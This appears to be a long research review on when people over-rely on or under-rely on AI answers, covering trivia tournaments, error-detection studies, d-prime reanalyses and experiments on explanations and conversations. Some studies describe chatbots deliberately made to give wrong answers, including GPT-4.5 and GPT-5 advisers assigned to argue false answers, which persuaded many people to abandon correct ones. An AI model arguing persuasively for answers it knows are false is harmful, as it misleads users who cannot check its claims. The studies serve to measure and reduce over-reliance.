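The difficulty of the question does not appear in this formula, so it matters only if it changes one of the three quantities. The effort of solving a problem can be very different from the effort of checking an answer. Solving a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If the AI says only which exit to use, the person has to solve the maze to check the answer. By this account, an explanation protects people from wrong answers only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile.

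The account predicts that people will accept more wrong answers on hard questions only when the answers are also hard to check. Long anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check, so they should cause little over-reliance. The colour of a uniform in a film is a simple question, but checking the answer means finding the scene. Crowd pictures don't help test the prediction, because checking a figure of 2,400 means counting the people, which makes the answer as hard to check as to work out.

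Evidence that the benefit of checking matters is easier to find. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research showing that people over-rely on AI less when checking is more worthwhile, and Shaw and Nave's participants caught about twice as many wrong answers when they had incentives and feedback. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who sees almost no chance of an error will not check an answer, however easy it is to do so.

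### Quiz players with AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who knew their subject and wanted to win. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the bonus questions, each team first agreed on an answer without AI help. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

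The researchers sorted the bonus questions by relative difficulty. A question counted as harder for one side if the other side's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher, and as hard for both if neither side reached 40% accuracy.

- Harder for humans: 45%
- Balanced: 26%
- Hard for both: 18%
- Harder for AI: 11%

These shares describe the tournament, not trivia in general, because the question writers targeted known weaknesses of people and machines. With newer models, the "harder for humans" share would probably be larger.

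Teams got 42.8% of answers right before seeing the AI's suggestions and 81.7% after. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. With the suggestions, teams also scored higher than the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking the better of their two AI answers, so the players were adding knowledge of their own.

In the paper's terms, a team under-relied if it kept its initial wrong answer even though an AI teammate had given the right one. It over-relied if it gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. The table lists each rate and the number of cases used to calculate it.

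| Situation | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Team was confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Team was unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| An AI backed the team's first answer | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI backed it | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

The two case totals add up to 1,664, although the paper reports only 1,440 bonus responses. Many of the 666 cases also seem to have involved no wrong advice. An AI backed the team's right answer in 604 of them, and the two AIs agreed with each other in 421, so both AIs must have been right in at least 359. That leaves at most 307 cases in which a team could have been misled. About 11 teams were misled, so the rate is closer to 4% than to 1.7%. Under-reliance may be understated as well, since the paper also reports that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time,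 which would leave 5.6%. Under-reliance still looks more common than over-reliance, but the gap looks smaller than in the headline figures.

How hard a question felt had a large effect on whether teams accepted an AI's answer. Teams that were wrong but confident missed 16.9% of their chances to switch to a right answer, compared with 1.1% for teams that were wrong and unsure. When teams had no answer or doubted the one they had, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

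Deferring to the AI when unsure was a good policy, even if it looks like blind acceptance. By the counts in the table, unsure teams had the right answer in only 34 of 854 cases (4%), while the AI was right in 73.4% of the cases in which teams had no confident answer. Confident teams had been right in 632 of 810 cases (78%), which is better than a typical AI teammate. The players' confidence was a good guide to whether they knew the answer, and the AI was usually accurate enough that they could use that confidence to decide when to defer, though the same habit would have served them badly on the film questions.

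In 31 cases, one AI backed a team's wrong answer while the other AI had the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%), and those 20 cases made up about half of all the chances teams missed in the tournaments. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

A simpler explanation is that the teams went with the majority, which was usually right. In 245 cases, the team started with the right answer and the AIs disagreed with each other. Neither AI agreed with the team in at most 62 of these, so in at least 183 the team and one AI were right and the other AI was wrong. The team and the AI that agreed with it were both wrong in only 31 cases, so the majority was right at least 85% of the time. A team with nothing else to go on should have kept its answer whenever one AI agreed with it, including in those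 31 cases. The players did have explanations to compare, so some of the 20 errors may have been avoidable, but the 64.5% is not in itself evidence of bias.

Players in the tournaments also learned where a model is weak. Teams could mute an AI teammate on the questions that players race to answer, and they muted up to 30% more on subjects where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. One team asked to mute its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" to the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, where the correct answer was Christ. On bonus questions where the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the course of play. The teams had constant feedback, which people seldom get when they ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash.

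### Expertise and under-reliance

Experts face fewer questions that are hard for them but not for the AI, so they should defer less often. But experts who are used to being right may also hold on to wrong answers.

According to the review by Raees and Papangelis, people who lack expertise tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex. The quiz results fit this only loosely. One of the strongest teams under-relied on its AI teammates and one of the weakest over-relied on them, while teams in the middle struck the best balance. Gor and colleagues describe skilled teams as especially likely to stick with a wrong answer once an AI has backed it, but also report that highly skilled players were better than less skilled ones at judging when to rely on the AI. Nine teams are too few to settle this. Confidence is probably a better guide than skill, since it far more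 clearly separated the teams that missed good advice from those that took it.

Bogert and colleagues looked for a related effect but found none. Participants who were better at estimating the size of crowds favoured the algorithm's advice over other people's about as much as everyone else.

### Difficulty in experiments with generative AI

Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance often leave out difficulty. Two 2026 experiments with generative AI did vary it. One measured how often people chose to use a chatbot on easier and harder tasks, and the other measured how people reacted when an AI tool failed at easy or hard tasks. Because they measured different things, their results neither confirm nor contradict each other. Neither experiment measured whether people accept more wrong answers as questions get harder.

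Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, let participants decide whether to use a chatbot on each of four small tasks. The tasks had easier and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. People used the chatbot on 38% of the easier versions and 57% of the harder ones. A separate group, asked what they would prefer to do, chose AI for 20% of the easier versions and 46% of the harder ones.

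The increase from 38% to 57% is what one would expect if people used AI to save effort, but they overestimated how much it would save. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues found that people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, while the actual difference was 7.5 seconds. On the easier versions, people who used the chatbot took ten seconds longer than people who worked alone, largely because of the time they spent writing prompts. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which also used 24 tasks, found that AI saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and none on easy ones. People may be equally wrong about the effort of checking a chatbot's answers, which matters for the cost-of-checking account because it depends on their estimates of that effort.

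The harder tasks mostly required more work. Someone who can name one medallist can probably name five, given a minute, so the result may not carry over to questions that people cannot answer at all. AI use also does not always rise with difficulty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment in which people used less AI-generated text as writing tasks required more advanced thinking.

To judge relative difficulty, people also need some idea of where a model tends to fail. Their own sense of difficulty is a fair guide on average. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that were easy for people were also easy for the models of the time, but they found no range of easy questions on which the models were dependable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that human estimates of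 difficulty predict a model's performance well, but that people make poor use of difficulty when they try to spot its errors. Human difficulty does not predict model performance in every study, however. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies in which models marked pupils' short answers, found that models did not reliably do badly on the questions that human markers disagreed on.

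People seem to assume a closer link than there is between what is difficult for humans and what is difficult for AI. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for language models too. It also cites Vafa and colleagues' finding that people can predict a human's performance on one task from their performance on another, but can't do the same for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

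Projection probably makes people warier of a model's answers to hard questions, but not enough to stop them deferring. The person in the earlier example has a 5% chance of knowing the element and the same chance of knowing the number of steps at the Boise post office. If they assume that hard questions are hard for the model too, they might give it a 40% chance of being right on each. They accept both answers because 40% is well above 5%, even though it is far too low for the element and far too high for the steps.

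If people expect a model to find the same tasks hard that they do, its failures on easy tasks should surprise them and make them less willing to use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth, so someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time should have bid about 25 cents.

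Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more, so they may have changed attitudes without changing behaviour.

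The bids were also surprisingly low. Someone who had seen nine successes in ten should have bid about 45 cents, not 27, if they expected the same rate to continue. Participants may have bid less partly because they were cautious about losing money or doubted their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves. But bids also responded weakly to errors. The average bid fell by only 6 cents between one error in ten and five in ten, while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents.

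## Telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning

The people who bid on the diagram tool had watched it succeed and fail, but someone who asks a chatbot a hard question usually sees only an answer and an explanation. If they can't check the answer directly, they can still judge the explanation, but this protects them only if they can tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning.

### Noticing, locating and correcting an error

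A reader may notice that an answer is wrong, find the faulty step, or know the right answer, and may do any one of these without the others. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces two exchanges that show the difference. In one, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student replied, "isnt it 12.167?" The student knew the right answer but didn't say where the calculation had gone wrong. In the other, a student asked how many sets share four members with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and two with {6, 7, 8, 9}. ChatGPT overlooked that 6 is on both lists. The student spotted this and asked whether it affected the answer, but didn't offer the right number.

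Noticing an error is enough to reject an answer, but rejecting it does little good unless the person has a better answer, looks the matter up, or suspends judgement. Someone who can also find the faulty step knows how much of the answer to keep.

*VArsity* (2025) reports on 30 power-engineering students who looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. On average, the students found 56% of the errors. One student first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was then unsure how to proceed. Solving a problem oneself is usually the most thorough way to check an answer, but it fails when the person and the model make the same mistake.

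Finding the faulty step also gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for locating errors, includes a model output with 97 steps.

### Kinds of reasoning error

The table gives a short specimen of five kinds of error.

| Error | Specimen | What is wrong | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | The scores 9, 12 and 18 add up to 37, so their mean is about 12.3. | They add up to 39, and the mean is 13. | The patience to redo the sum |
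| Invalid inference | Everyone with this infection has a fever. Sam has a fever, so Sam has the infection. | Other things cause fevers too. | A grasp of what "everyone with" does and does not imply |
| False premise | A Go board has 64 squares. One grain of rice on the first square, doubled on each square after it, puts 2⁶³ grains on the last. | A chessboard has 64 squares. A standard Go board is a 19 × 19 grid, which gives 361 positions. | A fact from outside the text |
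| Missing case | How many sets of numbers from 1 to 9 contain exactly four of 1–6 and exactly two of 6–9? Choose four from 1–5 (5 ways) and two from 7–9 (3 ways), which makes 15. | This leaves out the 30 sets that contain 6. The answer is 45. | The ability to think of a possibility that the text never mentions |
| Conclusion that does not follow from sound steps | Brazil has about 213 million people and South America about 430 million, so more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. | The figures give about half. | The habit of comparing the last line with the lines above it |

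A careful reader can catch the slip, the invalid inference and the Brazil error from the text alone. But a reader who checks only the doubling in the Go board example will find nothing wrong, because every step after the first sentence is correct. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses the term accumulation error for a step that is correct in itself but rests on a flawed premise.

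The Go board and Brazil specimens adapt material from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One participant accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer about the size of the Go board and noticed the mistake only after checking sources.

A missing case may be the hardest error to catch, since every sentence before the total can be true. Skipped steps can be hard to catch too. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert judges graded language models' solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. The most common errors were in the logic, and OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by labelling them "trivial". Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so these results don't show how often such errors occur now. But when a proof calls a missing step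 "trivial", the reader still has to work it out to know whether the proof is valid.

Some faulty explanations contain no false statements. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams. In six cases, the feedback treated two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, as interchangeable and did not mention that Spearman's also suits data that can only be ranked. The paper contrasts errors that students notice easily, which mostly waste their time, with convincingly worded ones that leave them with a wrong idea. Students who don't already know when to use Spearman's measure need the feedback most but are less able to spot the omission.

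*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Students say they catch obvious errors, such as invented references, in subjects they know. The paper infers that they miss subtler errors in unfamiliar subjects. This is likely, but students can't report errors they didn't notice, so measuring how many they miss requires an experimenter who knows where the errors are.

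### Measuring sensitivity

Psychologists have a standard measure of sensitivity, called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(84%) is about 1. Likewise, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2%) is about −2.

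In the model behind the formula, every answer leaves the reader with some doubt. Doubt follows one bell curve for wrong answers and another for right ones. The curves overlap, but wrong answers tend to cause more doubt. The reader rejects an answer when the doubt passes some threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the middles of the two curves, and it doesn't depend on where the reader sets the threshold.

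Suppose a reader rejects 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1. If the same reader becomes warier, they might reject 84% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. If they become less wary, they might reject 16% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. In all three cases d′ is about 1, although the difference between the two rates is 34 points in the first two cases and 14 in the third.

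The reader in the report's first table, who rejected 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, has a d′ of about 1.1. Someone who rejects answers at random has a d′ of 0, and a negative value means rejecting right answers more often than wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, d′ is about 0.3 for participants given neither money nor feedback and 1.2 for those given both.

The formula is accurate only if both bell curves are equally wide, and they may not be. Calculating d′ from a group's average rates also tends to understate a typical member's ability, because the average mixes wary readers with relaxed ones. Small differences in d′ between studies are therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

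### The length of an explanation

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people spot errors better in shorter or longer explanations. Their 24 participants, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, judged 15 answers to questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. A typical question asks whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. GPT-5 wrote each answer as a step-by-step analysis with a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers then planted an error in seven of the answers and left the other eight correct.

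Friedman and colleagues report how often participants judged the answers correctly, but not d′. The last column of this table shows d′, calculated by putting their estimates into the formula.

| Explanation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.3 |

On these figures, participants could not tell correct explanations from incorrect ones when the explanations were short, did fairly well when they were medium-length, and did little better than chance when they were long. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations give readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

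The evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for the catch rate is 13% to 42% for short explanations, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. The d′ for medium explanations is about 0.2 at the least favourable ends of the intervals, while the most favourable ends give 0.8 for short explanations and 1.4 for long ones. These combinations are extreme, but they show how easily the order could change. Each question also had only one explanation, of one length, and the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths. The medium group may have done best because it happened to contain two or three errors that were easier to see.

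The planted errors were also all of one kind. The researchers changed only the conclusion and left the steps before it intact, as in the Brazil example. Participants could catch these errors without outside knowledge by comparing the conclusion with the analysis above it. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Yet participants missed about half of the errors even in medium-length explanations. The experiment doesn't show how length affects people's ability to find an error in the middle of an argument, where a longer text gives them more places to look.

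*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives firmer evidence about length, from a larger set of experiments. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to exam-style and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbots don't normally show users these probabilities.

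The study measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers who saw the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. On the same assumptions as before, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 and about 0.3 respectively. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

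Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam-style questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM2 50%. But readers' unfamiliarity with the models' average accuracy can't explain the low AUC, because AUC depends only on whether readers rated right answers higher than wrong ones.

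In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a negligible difference. Readers gave lower ratings when the model sounded unsure. When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging the answers, but they didn't answer the exam-style questions any more accurately themselves.

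That last result fits the rule for reasonable deference. Few participants knew the subjects. When they overrode the model on the exam-style questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early experiment on whether explanations help people check facts. Eighty online workers, divided into five groups, judged whether claims were true. The claims had been written by other people to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims and got 59% right, while another also saw explanations from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and got 74% right. People who saw explanations got 87% right when the explanation was correct and 35% when it was wrong. People without help got 49% right on the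 claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, so the wrong explanations made people less accurate than having no explanation.

These figures amount to a catch rate of 35% and a false alarm rate of 13%, or a d′ of about 0.7. Readers had some ability to spot bad explanations, but they would have done slightly better by accepting every explanation, since ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims and readers were right about 74%. Readers often said they found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

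Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with an experiment that separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each question had two possible answers, so rejecting Theta's answer meant choosing the other one. The d′ values below are again calculated from the published rates.

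| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Over-reliance therefore rose and under-reliance fell, while sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. Sources were more useful because they led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

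The low values of d′ partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, although guessing would have been right half the time. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones before anyone read an explanation. The experiment is good evidence about the effects of explanations and sources, but not about how well people judge ordinary answers.

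Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, so if they benefited from sources, they did so without opening them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may also be more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked mostly stayed with the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate.

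Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One was the Brazil response. In another, Theta answered that skin has more water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions put some readers off, but most still accepted answers that the explanations themselves showed to be wrong.

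With only three such explanations, the difference could have come from the questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 604 people by putting contradictions into both right and wrong answers. Agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones. A short video presenting language models as machines made participants more sensitive to contradictions, lowering agreement with contradictory responses to 57%.

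However, readers can notice a contradiction without being able to tell whether the answer is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, half of the right answers also came with contradictory explanations, so rejecting contradictory responses did not help identify the wrong ones. Participants agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Among the natural responses in the earlier experiment, only wrong answers came with contradictions, so a contradiction was a useful warning. But nine of the twelve wrong explanations were consistent, and a reader who looked only for contradictions would have missed them.

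### Planted errors, novices and experts

The experiments with Theta asked people about facts that few of them knew. People learning a subject, by contrast, read an explanation in order to understand it and often have a textbook to check it against. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied whether such learners catch errors. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants worked through practice problems and could use an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it well.

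According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but scores on the practice problems suggest that most did not notice. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

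Participants missed errors partly because many of them checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That method works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner has few beliefs to check against, and some of those may be wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, and participants who trusted it less caught more errors. A later paper from the same team, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), adds that learners miss errors when they have too much to take in at once or care more about finishing the task than about learning.

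Engineering students did far better in another study. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to physics problems. Two were wrong because of errors the model itself had made. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions and 21% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2.

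It probably helped that many of the students could have solved the problems themselves, since they had taken or were taking courses in the subjects, the problems came from standard tests of basic concepts, and the solutions were short. It probably also helped that the survey asked directly whether each solution was correct, whereas the statistics learners had to become suspicious on their own while doing other work. The study used only four problems, so different ones could have changed the result a good deal. Even so, it shows that people can catch errors at a high rate when they know the material and are looking for mistakes.

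Even at these rates, students would not always do better by acting on their doubts. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 5 wrong solutions and 20 right ones out of 100. Replacing the rejected solutions with their own would improve accuracy only if they could solve more than about 81% of such problems alone, by the earlier formula and assuming their mistakes are independent of the model's.

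*When LLMs Hallucinate* found some evidence in mathematics tutoring that expertise makes errors easier to spot. Learners who scored higher on a test beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the task, yet they learned more than learners who got no feedback. They also rated their feedback as more useful than learners with error-free feedback rated theirs. Working out what was wrong may have taught them something, though that explanation is hard to reconcile with the statistics study, where errors did a lot of harm.

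Experts miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience rated teaching videos from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong and had already committed to their own ratings, but they caught only 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10% (d′ of about 1.1). Opinions differ on what makes a good teaching video, so a wrong rating is harder to identify than a wrong sum. The result shows that expertise and a warning don't guarantee a high catch rate, but it is weak evidence of how well experts follow an argument.

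For computer code, the closest evidence comes from a study, cited by Deutsch and Oca, of natural errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases.

| Study | Readers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learners of introductory statistics | about 15% | – | – |
| Si and colleagues | Online workers checking difficult claims | 35% | 13% | 0.7 |
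| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
| *VArsity* | Power-engineering students | 56% | – | – |
| Deutsch and Oca | Engineering students | 92% | 21% | 2.2 |

The rates at which people caught a model's errors range from 15% to 92% across the studies. The studies don't show how much of this range is due to expertise, because no two of them used the same errors. The two groups of engineering students had similar training, but one had to find three separate errors in a solution, while the other only had to decide whether each solution was right. Whether people were looking for errors and whether they could have solved the problem themselves probably matter at least as much as their formal qualifications.

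### What an explanation leaves out

Kim and colleagues point out that a model's explanation gives reasons why its answer is supposed to be correct, but need not describe how the model arrived at that answer, although people often read it that way. For example, to get explanations for Theta's wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it supplied reasons. They did the same for the right answers. The resulting explanations resembled those that ChatGPT gave when they simply asked it the question.

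How the model reached its answer matters little if the reader can check every step. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, and anyone can confirm that 213 million is less than two-thirds of 430 million. The model's process matters more when the reader has to take some steps on trust. Someone who doesn't know Brazil's population would want to know whether the model looked the figure up or invented it, but a fluent paragraph may read the same in both cases.

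## Questioning the model during a conversation

A user who wonders whether a model looked up Brazil's population or made it up can ask. In most of the experiments on explanations, people read a fixed text, so they could reject it but could not ask about it. A model's reply to a question might reveal a contradiction or a missing step, but it also gives the model another chance to persuade the user.

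### Learning whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on advice in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. Most were about physics, probability or logic, and the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size (on day 9, not day 5). Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

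The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial answer. Some groups learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

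The table shows how many participants adopted the AI adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Average confidence beforehand | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

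People took account of the adviser's record only when they had feedback. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 48% and 38% in experiment 3 could easily be chance.) In experiment 2, participants without feedback rated the always-right adviser as making fewer incorrect statements than the other two, but they followed all three equally often.

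In experiment 3, the fifth question was always one the participant had answered correctly, so the adviser was always defending a wrong answer. The 67% is therefore the share of people who gave up a right answer to an adviser with a perfect record. Feedback taught people which adviser to trust, but it also made them more likely to accept the good adviser's first mistake. It raised the catch rate from 52% to 79% among people with the bad adviser and lowered it from 62% to 33% among people with the good one.

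Trusting the good adviser was sensible under the rule for reasonable deference, because the adviser had been right all four times, including on two questions where the participant had been confidently wrong. Strong confidence was also a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Following the bad adviser is harder to defend. In experiment 1, 61% of participants adopted its answer after seeing it make four errors in four conversations, although they later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They were unsure of their own answers, but its record gave them no reason to prefer its answer. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can pick the option it advises against.

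In experiment 4, participants who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting a model and lose that trust only when they see evidence of its errors. Outside a quiz or an experiment, people may not see that evidence for years, if ever.

### Whether talking exposes errors

Experiment 3 also included a group that could not talk to the adviser. These participants saw a single message naming the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. On the fifth question, where the adviser was always wrong, the message persuaded 17% of people. Conversations persuaded 42%, even though people in them could reply to the adviser.

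The results on the first four questions are more encouraging. Among people without feedback who disagreed with the adviser, conversations persuaded 81% when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% when the adviser was right and 32% when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.9 for conversations and −0.2 for hints, so something in the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It may have been asking questions, or merely reading an argument, which the hints did not contain. To separate the two, an experiment would need a group that read a fixed argument.

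Participants were confident about those four questions, and confidence turned out to matter. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments, using only conversations in which the adviser's record could not be confused with the truth of its current answer. They then estimated how persuasion by an AI adviser varied with a person's confidence. The estimates translate into these rates:

| Confidence beforehand | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
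|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 17% | 0.0 |
| 90% | 40% | 23% | 0.5 |

When people were 50% confident in their own answer, a false answer from the model was as persuasive as a true one. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were right were harder to mislead, though the model still persuaded most of them to give up the right answer.

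People usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and on those questions conversation did not help them tell true answers from false ones. For someone who knows little about a subject, each reply may only add claims that they cannot check. Longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion in experiment 2, but length made no difference in experiments 3 and 4. Self-rated expertise in physics, probability or logic did not predict resistance to persuasion, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

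Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online and told which side to argue. Across all questions, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, the AI succeeded 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% of the time when it had been right on half the questions before. A perfect record made no clear difference for human advisers (51% against 45%).

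The human advisers knew little about the questions. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A good record may not help an adviser much if the adviser gives bad reasons. The comparison shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than a random stranger, but it doesn't show that people would prefer GPT-5 to an expert such as a pharmacist.

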